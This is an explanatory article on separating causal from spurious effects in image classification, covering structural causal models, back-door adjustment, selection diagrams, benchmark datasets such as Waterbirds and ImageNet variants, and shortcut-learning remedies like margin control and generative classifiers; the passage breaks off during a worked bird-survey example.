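# Separating causal from spurious effects in image classification, and the assumptions this requires

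## Image classifiers, changing environments and the causal terms needed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. It is usually a neural network trained on pictures that people have already labelled, and it can work very well on further pictures from the same collection but poorly on pictures from elsewhere. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard network trained on these pictures reached 97.3% accuracy on test pictures, weighted to match the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The usual explanation is that the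 network relies partly on the background, which works for most of these pictures but can lead to errors when, for example, a waterbird appears over land. The problem did not show up in training accuracy, because the network labelled essentially every training picture correctly, including the few waterbirds on land.

More recent networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into scenes that ranged from closely related to unrelated, then tested 35 models on the images, including CLIP, which learns from images together with text. On average, every model became less accurate as the scene became less related to the object, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related scenes. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose as the scene became less related.

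Ordinary training teaches a network P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given an image X. This probability reflects both the image's effect on the label and associations that hold only where the training images came from. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia et al., 2022) draws on the theory of causation and proposes instead to classify with P(Y|do(X)), the distribution of the label when someone intervenes to set the image.

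### The prediction task

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style, with its own way of producing images. Researchers often call it a "domain". The source is the environment or environments that supply the training data, and the target is the new one where people use the classifier. Test images are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from an environment whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

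In domain generalisation, the designer has labelled images from the source and has to predict labels in the target. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, distinguish this task from domain adaptation, in which the designer can also use some target images, labelled or not. They assume several source environments and a record of which environment each image came from. Mao and colleagues do not assume this record, so their setting is closer to that of someone who collects pictures from the internet.

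Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training pairs, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i loss(θ; x_i, y_i)

With the usual losses and enough data, the trained network approximates P(Y|X) in the source and outputs the most probable label. This is sensible if the target produces images and labels in the same way as the source, since it uses all the information in the picture. But the average loss does not distinguish the bird's beak from the lake behind it, so if both help to predict the label in the source, ERM can lower the loss by using both.

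### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how the data came about. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it as having four parts: background variables whose causes lie outside the model, observed variables, a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

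Take an invented bird survey. Each photograph arrives with a note of the site, coast or woodland, and an annotator who sees both the photograph and the note writes down "waterbird" or "landbird". The dataset that reaches the classifier's designers keeps the photographs and the labels but not the notes. Write U for the site, U_X for everything else that shapes the photograph (the individual bird, the light, the camera) and U_Y for the annotator's slips. The model has two functions:

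x = f_X(u, u_X)

y = f_Y(x, u, u_Y)

The causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows that matter here are U → X, U → Y and X → Y. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including it. A modeller who draws no arrow from U_X to Y, for instance, assumes that light and camera affect the label only through the image. The site U is a confounder, an unobserved common cause of the image and the label. It changes how the image looks and influences the annotator when the bird is hard to make out.

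The do-operator describes an intervention, written do(X = x), that replaces the function f_X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the survey, this would mean putting the same photograph x in every record, whatever site the note gives, and letting the annotators work as usual. P(y|do(x)) is the share of records that would then get the label y. P(y|x) is the share labelled y among the records that contained x without the intervention, and if x shows open water, those records come mostly from the coast.

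### Open and blocked paths

A path in a causal graph is any unbroken sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. An open path can carry association between its two ends and a blocked path cannot. Pearl and Bareinboim give the standard rule, known as d-separation. Conditioning on a set of variables (that is, looking only at cases where they take given values) blocks a path in either of two situations:

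- the path contains a node in the set that sends out an arrow along the path;
- two arrows of the path collide at a node that is outside the set and has no descendant in it.

The path X ← U → Y falls under the first clause. It is open when we don't condition on the site, and comparing only photographs from the same site blocks it.

Oddly, the second clause means that conditioning on a common effect opens a path that was blocked before. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Neither result carries information about the other, but once a witness reports at least one tail, a head on the first coin means a tail on the second.

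The same effect occurs with photographs. Suppose some survey teams like to photograph birds beside ponds and others do not, regardless of whether the site is coast or woodland. A picture can then show water because the site is on the coast or because the team looked for a pond. If a picture shows water, learning that the team likes ponds makes it less likely that the site is on the coast, and so less likely that the annotator had a note saying "coast". The path is habit → X ← U → Y, and its arrows collide at the picture. The team's habit does not affect how anyone labels a given picture, but among pictures that look alike it is informative about the label. A classifier that uses P(Y|X) always conditions on the picture, so this path is always open for it.

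### The back-door formula

A back-door path is a path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X. The survey has one, X ← U → Y. If somebody had kept the site notes, the designers could compute the causal effect from the ordinary records by back-door adjustment:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u)

In words: split the records by site, find how often annotators give x the label y at each site, and average the results, weighting each site by its overall frequency. Ordinary conditioning averages the same quantities with different weights:

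P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

Suppose half of all records come from the coast and half from woodland. Let x be a blurred, dark bird with water behind it, a kind of picture nine times as common on the coast as in woodland, so 90% of records with such a picture are coastal. Annotators call it a waterbird 90% of the time if the note says coast and 40% of the time if it says woodland. Then P(waterbird|x) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, while P(waterbird|do(x)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The 20-point gap arises entirely because such pictures come mostly from the coast.

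The formula works for any set of variables that blocks every back-door path and that X does not affect. It also requires positivity, which means that every combination of picture and site has non-zero probability in the data. When the confounder is unobserved, another formula, front-door adjustment, can sometimes recover the effect using a variable that lies between X and Y.

### Identifiability and selection diagrams

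A causal quantity is identifiable when the observed distribution and the assumed graph together determine its value. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, any two fully specified models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution must also give the same value for the quantity. P(waterbird|do(x)) is not identifiable from the survey without its notes. A second survey, in which the annotators never read the notes and call x a waterbird 85% of the time at either site, could have exactly the same distribution of photographs and labels as the first, but its P(waterbird|do(x)) would be 0.85 instead of 0.65. Collecting more photographs would not help, because both models would still fit them.

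To compare two environments, Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal graph that both share and keep all its arrows. They then add a node S with an arrow into each variable whose function or background distribution might differ between the two, and call the result a selection diagram. The substantive assumptions are the missing arrows from S, because a variable without one is assumed to get its value in the same way in both environments. If the bird survey's source and target differ only in how strongly the teams prefer ponds, the diagram has one added arrow, S → X. If the target's annotators also follow a different handbook, it needs S → Y as well.

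Mao and colleagues use the one-arrow diagram for image recognition in general. In their model, the image comes from two unobserved inputs, x = f_X(u_X, u_XY), and the label comes from the image and one of those inputs, y = f_Y(x, u_XY). U_XY, which they call the concept vector, represents whatever gives rise to both the object's core features, such as a waterbird's wings and flippers, and its label. U_X covers nuisances such as the background. The node S, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, points only to X, so the way images arise may differ between the two environments while the labelling and the distribution of concepts stay fixed. Intervening on the image removes every arrow into X, including the one from S, so P(Y|do(X)) is the same in both environments under this diagram.

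In Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, a quantity is transportable when one can compute it for the target from the stated assumptions, experimental results and observations from the source, and observations from the target. An image dataset normally contains no experiments, so an effect can be transportable by this definition even when the designer cannot compute it from source images and labels alone.

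### Where the approach comes from

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have long asked when a finding carries over to another population, usually under the heading of external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that this literature consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and seldom says which assumptions would license the transfer. Their leading example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age z is the same in both cities, the answer is to reweight the age-specific effects by New York's age distribution P*(z):

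P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

If z is language proficiency, and only a proxy for unmeasured age, the right formula depends on why the cities differ. The Los Angeles result applies without reweighting if New Yorkers are the same ages and just learn the language earlier, but not if they are older. The measured data can look the same in both cases, which is the argument for including the source of the difference in a diagram.

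*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives a test for transportability based on do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. An effect is transportable if the rules can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without "do". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) covers arbitrary selection diagrams.

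Work on images came later. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020), which Chengzhi Mao, lead author of the 2022 paper, wrote with other colleagues, contrasts P(Y|do(X)) with P(Y|X). Its causal graph has an unobserved confounder that affects both image and label, and its method uses an image generator to imitate interventions on the image. In 2022, Mao and colleagues added the selection diagram and tried to avoid generated interventions by using the representations that neural networks compute from images.

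### The datasets

Waterbirds is the dataset of pasted birds from the opening example. Sagawa and colleagues took the birds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the backgrounds (ocean, lake, two kinds of forest) from Places, a collection of scenes. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water.

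Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits, and has two versions. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built the two-class version for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Its labels mark whether a digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but a random 25% of them are wrong. The digit's colour, red or green, matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in testing. Mao and colleagues use the ten-class version, from *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, which keeps the ten digits as classes and gives each digit two background colours in training. The link between colour and digit no longer holds in the test set.

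PACS takes its name from its four environments: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li and colleagues assembled 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Researchers usually train a model on three of the environments and test it on the fourth.

The other three datasets build on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose most common version has 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-Rendition, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of those classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and embroideries. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has seen few such images. The researchers searched for renditions mainly on Flickr, paid crowd workers to filter the results and then had graduate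 students check them.

Haohan Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). It has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found the sketches through image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name. When a class had fewer than 50 left after cleaning, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

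*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ImageNet-9 backgrounds test. Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine coarse classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from the same class, a random class or the next class in the list. In the adversarial version, which Mao and colleagues use, the tester looks for a background that makes the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

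## How the labels were made, and whether image and label are confounded

The bird survey had a confounder because the annotators read the site notes. If they had seen only the photographs, the site could have influenced the label only through the photograph, and P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)) would have been equal. So we need to find out how the labels were made, and draw a causal graph that matches, before estimating anything. Researchers have used at least four graphs for image classification, and P(Y|do(X)) is worth estimating in only some of them.

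### Four graphs

Mao and colleagues draw an arrow from the image to the label because a person looks at the picture and then labels it. They deliberately depart from earlier work on image generation, which often drew this arrow the other way. The hidden concept vector confounds image and label, because the labeller chooses the label using an understanding of the same concepts that shaped the picture.

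Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, keep the arrow from image to label but split the hidden common causes in two. D stands for features specific to an environment, such as the texture that painters give to giraffes. U stands for features that do not depend on the environment, such as the grey of elephants, which might lead a classifier to label a grey dog as an elephant. Both have arrows to the image and to the label, so

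P(y|x) = Σ_{d,u} P(d,u|x) P(y|x,d,u)

This is the formula for ordinary conditioning from the bird survey, with d and u in place of the site. Back-door adjustment would replace the weights P(d,u|x) with P(d,u), but nobody has recorded D or U. Nguyen and colleagues also expect the distribution of D to differ between environments. If D affects the label directly, the back-door weights differ too, so P(Y|do(X)) can change from one environment to the next. Mao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the distribution of concepts stays fixed.

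The giraffe and elephant examples are also a little awkward as cases of confounding. An annotator sees in the picture that the elephant is grey, and the arrow from image to label already covers that. To be a confounder, the colour would also have to influence the label by another route. The animal is grey because it is an elephant, so an arrow from the class to the image seems more natural.

That arrow is the whole graph in some medical datasets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, consider close-up photographs of skin lesions labelled by biopsy. The biopsy result stands in for melanoma, which changes how the lesion looks, so the label causes the image. To find the direction of the arrow, they suggest imagining that somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand and asking whether the label could have come out differently. A biopsy result would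 stay the same. But if a dermatologist looks at the lesion and labels it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", edits could change the label, so the arrow runs from image to label. The same photographs can therefore need different graphs, depending on which label the designer uses.

When the label causes the image and the image does not cause the label, P(Y|do(X)) is useless to a classifier. Intervening on the image removes the only arrow between them, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y) for every image x. For example, retouching a patient's photograph does not change whether the patient has cancer.

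For problems of this kind, Little and Badawy (2020), in *Causal bootstrapping*, aim at P(X|do(Y)) instead, the distribution of images when someone sets the label. They took handwritten 2s and 6s and made brightness a common cause of digit and image. A standard classifier (a random forest) reached 96% accuracy on new images with the same link between brightness and digit, but 58% once the link was gone. Their remedy needs a record of the brightness u. To build a new training set, they draw images for each label y with weights

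w_n = 1[y_n = y] / (N · P(y|u_n))

where N is the number of images and 1[y_n = y] is 1 if image n has label y and 0 otherwise. A 2 with the brightness typical of 6s has a small P(y|u), so it gets a large weight. After this resampling, the classifier got more than 90% right on the images without the link.

The simplest graph has only an arrow from image to label. It applies when the annotator sees only the image. Castro and colleagues' example is a radiologist who outlines a tumour on a brain scan. If the radiologist also knows the diagnosis, the disease affects both the scan and the outline, so it confounds them.

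| Source of the label | Arrows | Effect of setting the image |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller who shares hidden information with the image | X → Y, X ← U_XY → Y | Differs from the ordinary prediction |
| A labeller influenced by environment-specific and general features | X → Y, X ← D → Y, X ← U → Y | Differs from the ordinary prediction and may vary between environments |
| A test or event that precedes the image | Y → X | None; the labels keep their overall frequencies |
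| A labeller who sees only the image | X → Y | Same as the ordinary prediction |

### Does the concept affect the label directly?

Without the arrow from the concept vector to the label, Mao and colleagues' graph would have no confounding to remove. Including the arrow means assuming that two records with exactly the same pixels could get different labels, depending on how the pixels were produced.

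Information about the scene could confound image and label if it affected the label other than through the picture. A labeller's general understanding of waterbirds cannot, because a confounder has to vary from record to record and help to produce the image. That understanding is the same for every picture, so it belongs in the function f_Y, and it had no part in producing the photograph.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators chose a class, typed its names into several search engines and collected the results. The query fixed the label before anyone looked at the image. Crowd workers then saw a description of the class and a grid of images, and ticked those that contained an object of that class. They never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) lists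 PASCAL, COCO and Places among other datasets whose makers first fixed the concepts and then searched for images.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a toy terrier and captions it "toy terrier". A search engine finds the picture through the caption, and the picture is given the label "toy terrier". The dog has caused both the picture and the label, and part of its effect on the label does not pass through the pixels. This is roughly what would have to happen for the disputed arrow to exist.

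How much this matters depends on how often the image alone doesn't determine the label. Tsipras and colleagues collected new annotations for 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For nearly 40% of them, annotators who judged one label at a time accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. When annotators instead picked the main object from a short list that included the ImageNet label, they agreed with ImageNet on only about 80% of images. Objects from several classes appeared in 2,156 of the images, and in 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the ImageNet label. For example, a photo of a soldier in a spiked helmet fits both "pickelhaube" and "military uniform", and its ImageNet label depended on which search query was used to find it.

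But the labels also depended heavily on the workers' inspection of the images. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a set of Flickr images gathered by keyword without a human check, in which only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class. Better procedures can also reduce the influence of the query. Tsipras and colleagues' annotators accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidate labels side by side, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a similar relabelling of the validation set. Such labels make the graph with a single arrow from image to label more plausible.

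There is also a case for a different graph, because the original workers could reject an image but could not give it another label. In Castro and colleagues' editing test, editing an image might therefore have kept it out of ImageNet but would not have moved it to another class. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, accordingly draw arrows from the class to both the image and its caption, and from the image to the workers' decision to keep it. They think this selection made ImageNet's pictures too stereotypical.

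To test this, they built a counterpart, LAIONet, by choosing images from a large web collection using only their captions. It has 822,000 images from 915 ImageNet classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and its images were significantly more varied in almost two-thirds of the classes. The images do not seem to be harder, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets. Shirali and Hardt also examined three versions of ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. The images resembled LAIONet more when a smaller share of workers had picked them. If workers prefer typical pictures, they may also strengthen the association between an object and its usual background, with no hidden concept involved.

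So the arrow from concept to label is defensible for ImageNet, although captions and queries support it better than the labeller's understanding does. It is harder to defend for Waterbirds, one of the datasets on which Mao and colleagues report their largest gains. The Waterbirds labels came with the cut-out birds, before anyone chose a background. Nobody labelled the finished picture, so a different background would not change the label.

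Direct confounding is most plausible in clinical records. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report may rest on blood tests as well as the scan, and that annotators often know the patient's records. The hospital may still have those records, so a designer can sometimes adjust for them. Choosing the causal graph remains difficult in practice. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies and lists uncertain causal graphs and hidden confounding among the field's open problems.

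### When the image settles the label

Suppose the annotator really does see only the picture. Then y = f_Y(x, u_Y), where u_Y stands for slips that have nothing to do with how the picture arose. If the target's annotators work in the same way, then for any picture x

P*(y|x) = P(f_Y(x, u_Y) = y) = P(y|x) = P(y|do(x))

where the star marks the target. Different cameras, backgrounds or animals change how often x turns up, but not what the annotator does with it. The equation holds only for pictures that have non-zero probability in both environments. Photographs alone do not determine P(Y|X) for pencil sketches, because two functions can agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch. Castro and colleagues give the same warning about kinds of variation that are missing from the training data.

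Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reach the same conclusion from a condition on the image. They call a feature s(x) a perfect stable feature if it determines the label, y = d(s(x)) for some function d, in every environment. They argue that tasks with such a feature are common, and they include Waterbirds because the bird's body determines the label. The condition can hold whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. In Waterbirds the label came before the picture, so P(Y|do(X)) is P(Y), but P(Y|X) is the same in training and testing because anyone who can see the bird can tell what it is.

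A classifier that had learned P(Y|X) exactly would therefore classify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water well, and the training set contains some of each. But ordinary networks do much worse on these combinations. Many functions fit a finite set of pictures, and the errors must come from which of these functions training produces, not from confounding.

### A linear model that does not need its shortcut

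Puli and colleagues study this choice in a model simple enough for proofs. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a shortcut z and an input vector x with d entries:

z = y with probability ρ, otherwise −y

x = (B·z, y, δ)

The second entry of x is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining d − 2 entries, δ, are independent standard normal noise. The factor B makes the shortcut larger than the stable feature, much as the background takes up more of a picture than the bird does.

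The experiment used d = 300 and B = 10, with 1,000 training examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and 1,000 test examples in which it agreed 10% of the time. The classifier was linear, f(x) = w·x, and was trained by gradient descent on the usual log-loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). A weight on the second entry alone would have classified every example correctly. The trained model got 100% of the training examples right but less than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled.

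Accuracy was about 90% on new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label (the shortcut group) and about 30% on the rest (the leftover group). Since the leftover group makes up 90% of the test set, overall accuracy is roughly 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%.

The explanation turns on the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is also confident. Log-loss keeps falling as margins grow. When some linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on log-loss ends up pointing in the direction of the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector (by sum of squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution can depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Let k be the number of training examples in the leftover group and n the total. There are constants C₁,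 C₂ and N₀ such that if

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin weights satisfy B·w_z > w_y. The left side is the size of the shortcut's contribution to the output and the right side is the size of the stable feature's. In the leftover group the two pull in opposite directions, so accuracy on new leftover examples is at most 50%.

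Intuitively, relying on the shortcut can take less squared weight than relying on the stable feature. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1. With B = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the shortcut group the same margin with a hundredth of the squared weight. This misclassifies the leftover training examples, but the model can correct that by memorising their noise. If the weights on the noise entries are proportional to the sum of y_i·δ_i over the leftover group, each leftover example's own noise raises its margin in proportion to d. For the shortcut group, the noise mostly cancels, so its effect on the margin grows only as √d. With enough dimensions and a small enough leftover group, the shortcut plus memorised noise therefore takes less total squared weight than the stable feature. The memorised noise doesn't help the model classify new leftover examples,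 because their noise is different.

The model in the simulation has 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so the effect does not require an excess of parameters, which is a common explanation for shortcuts. Puli and colleagues also saw the effect with a penalty on large weights and in neural networks. The theorem is less informative about real datasets because it leaves the constants unspecified. The simulation has about 100 leftover examples in 1,000, which is at the edge of the condition k < n/10.

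### Training for equal margins

A classifier that used only the stable feature would give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for their model when d < n. If all training examples have the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 the weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0). Any weight on the shortcut would make the two groups' margins differ, and with more examples than dimensions the noise cannot exactly cancel that difference.

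They therefore replace log-loss with losses that stop rewarding confidence beyond some point, which they call margin control. One version adds λ·f(x)² to the log-loss, a penalty other researchers had introduced as "spectral decoupling". Another follows the log-loss up to a chosen margin and then rises again. They tested four such losses on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender serves as a shortcut. They compared these with other methods, including two that train twice and use the first network to guess which examples lack the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut, averaged over two runs. In the last two columns, the researchers had no shortcut labels, even for tuning.

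| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Waterbirds, no record | CelebA, no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 75.2% | 71.7% | 53.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% | 81.1% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| Margin control (four losses) | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% |

Every version beat ERM on both image datasets and on a text dataset of online comments. The advantage is clearest when there is no record of the shortcut, which is probably the more common situation in practice. Ordinary tuning may achieve some of the same gain. On CelebA, changing ERM's learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep the margins from growing. On Waterbirds, where the bird is supposed to determine the label, about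 a fifth of the worst group is still misclassified.

### Generative classifiers

Another remedy is to train a generative classifier, which learns P(X|Y), the distribution of images for each label, and picks the label with the largest P(x|y)·P(y), following Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this with diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. They add noise to a picture, have the model predict that noise given each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error.

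On Waterbirds this classifier reached 79.4% on the worst group, against 32.2% for ERM. The other results also favoured it:

- 69.4% against 50.5% on the worst group of CelebA;
- 90.8% against 78.3% on Camelyon17, where the tissue slides in the test set come from a hospital outside the training data;
- 35.8% against 27.5% on the worst region of FMoW, a satellite dataset whose test images also come from a different period.

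These figures are not comparable with those in Puli and colleagues' table, because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and tuned for accuracy on data like the training set.

Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier stops learning too soon. Once it can label most pictures by their backgrounds, the loss on those pictures is close to zero, and training on them no longer teaches it much about birds. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it always has something left to learn. To check this, they measured the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights in training, on a text dataset. The gradients from the majority examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one. They also found that learning to generate text is not enough by itself. Adding that goal to an ordinary classifier left worst-group accuracy at about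 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

A generative classifier still learns that waterbirds tend to appear over water. It does better only if the bird provides stronger evidence than the background. Li and colleagues show this with a Gaussian model much like Puli and colleagues' example, except that the core feature is normally distributed around the label with standard deviation σ. They compare logistic regression, which learns P(Y|X), with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative method. With σ = 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples.

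A short calculation suggests why. LDA adds up a score for each feature. With unlimited data and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, a typical core value contributes 2/σ². For σ = 0.15 this is about 89, far more than the shortcut's 4.4. For σ = 0.6 it is only about 5.6, so a slightly untypical bird on the wrong background is enough to change the result. Classifying with a diffusion model also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to process each picture many times for every label. Li and colleagues call the amount currently needed impractically high.

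### Is the maximum margin the whole explanation?

Other work suggests that shortcuts have more than one cause. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, they drew a circle and a square in each image and made the colour of each shape predictive of the label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a picture, influence classification so strongly.

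They also found that linear models were relatively free of this bias, and that adding nonlinear layers and depth increased it. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' finding that a linear model failed badly, because their model depends on noise to memorise the leftover examples, and the inputs in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data contain only the two features and no separate noise.

A more direct challenge came in February 2026. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters, where the examples with the shortcut form large clusters and the exceptions small ones. They trained with squared error, which does not drive margins upwards without limit. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

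w_k = π_k·m_k / (v + π_k·m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 45% of the data each and two small ones with 5% each, all with m = 1. If v = 0.1, the weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. If v = 0.001, they are nearly equal, at about 1.00 and 0.98. So the network leans towards the shortcut when examples vary a lot within their clusters, even though nothing is maximising the margin. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, log-loss training approaches the squared-error solution, which means that margin control can leave this part of the problem untouched.

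The disagreement with Puli and colleagues seems to arise from how cleanly the image shows the stable feature. In Puli and colleagues' model, one entry of x is exactly the label, so a linear classifier can give every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues' clusters are noisy in every direction, so no linear classifier can do that, and the best compromise favours the large clusters. Their proofs cover only linear networks and Gaussian clusters, though small nonlinear networks behaved similarly in their experiments. Real photographs are probably closer to the noisy case. A person may be able to determine the label from a bird's body even though the network's last layer represents the body rather noisily. That would be consistent with the modest gains from margin control on Waterbirds.

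### Questions to ask of a dataset

Castro and colleagues recommend collecting everything known about how a dataset arose and drawing the diagram last. For an image classifier, these questions do most of the work:

1. Could the label have been different if someone had edited the picture beforehand? If not, the label causes the image or the two have a common cause. P(Y|do(X)) is then just P(Y), and the designer should work with P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) instead.
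2. What could the labeller see besides the picture? Captions, file names, site notes and test results are all possible confounders. If they still exist, they are worth keeping, because back-door adjustment needs them.
3. Did a label exist before anyone looked at the picture? If a search query supplied it, find out whether the people who checked it could change it or only reject the picture.
4. Which pictures are missing, and who left them out? Doctors send patients for a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels under-represents harmless-looking lesions.
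5. Do new annotators who see only the picture arrive at the same labels? This costs little to try on a few hundred images. If they nearly always agree with the dataset, the picture more or less settles the label, and any shortcuts probably come from training. Margin control or a generative classifier is then a more natural remedy than removing a confounder. If they often disagree, and the original labels follow the caption or the hospital in those cases, a hidden common cause is more likely.

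## What changes between environments, what stays the same, and what training data can reveal

If the answers to these questions point to a hidden common cause, the graph of Mao and colleagues fits the dataset. They state three propositions for this graph: P(Y|X) differs between the source and the target, P(Y|do(X)) is the same in both, and source images and labels do not determine P(Y|do(X)). The first needs a small correction, and the second is weaker than it may seem. Both points are easiest to see with numbers.

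### A survey with two kinds of picture

Return to the invented bird survey, and suppose the photographs are so blurred that only the background is recognisable. A picture shows either water (X = 1) or trees (X = 0). The site is the coast (U = 1) or woodland (U = 0), and half of the records come from each. An annotator sees the picture and the site note, then writes "waterbird" (Y = 1) with these probabilities:

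| | Coast (U = 1) | Woodland (U = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Water (X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Trees (X = 0) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the source environment, the background matches the site in 90% of records (water on the coast, trees in woodland). In the target environment, it matches in only 10%, because the survey teams prefer woodland ponds and coastal trees. Nothing else differs between the two environments. The classifier receives the pictures without the notes.

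### Two weightings of the same quantities

As in the earlier blurred bird example, the ordinary prediction is the average of the numbers in this table weighted by P(u|x), and the causal effect is their average weighted by P(u).

Half of all pictures show water in either environment. In the source, 90% of those water pictures come from the coast, and in the target 10% do. For a water picture this gives

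- P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 in the source;
- P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 in the target;
- P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 in both.

For a picture of trees the corresponding numbers are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.4.

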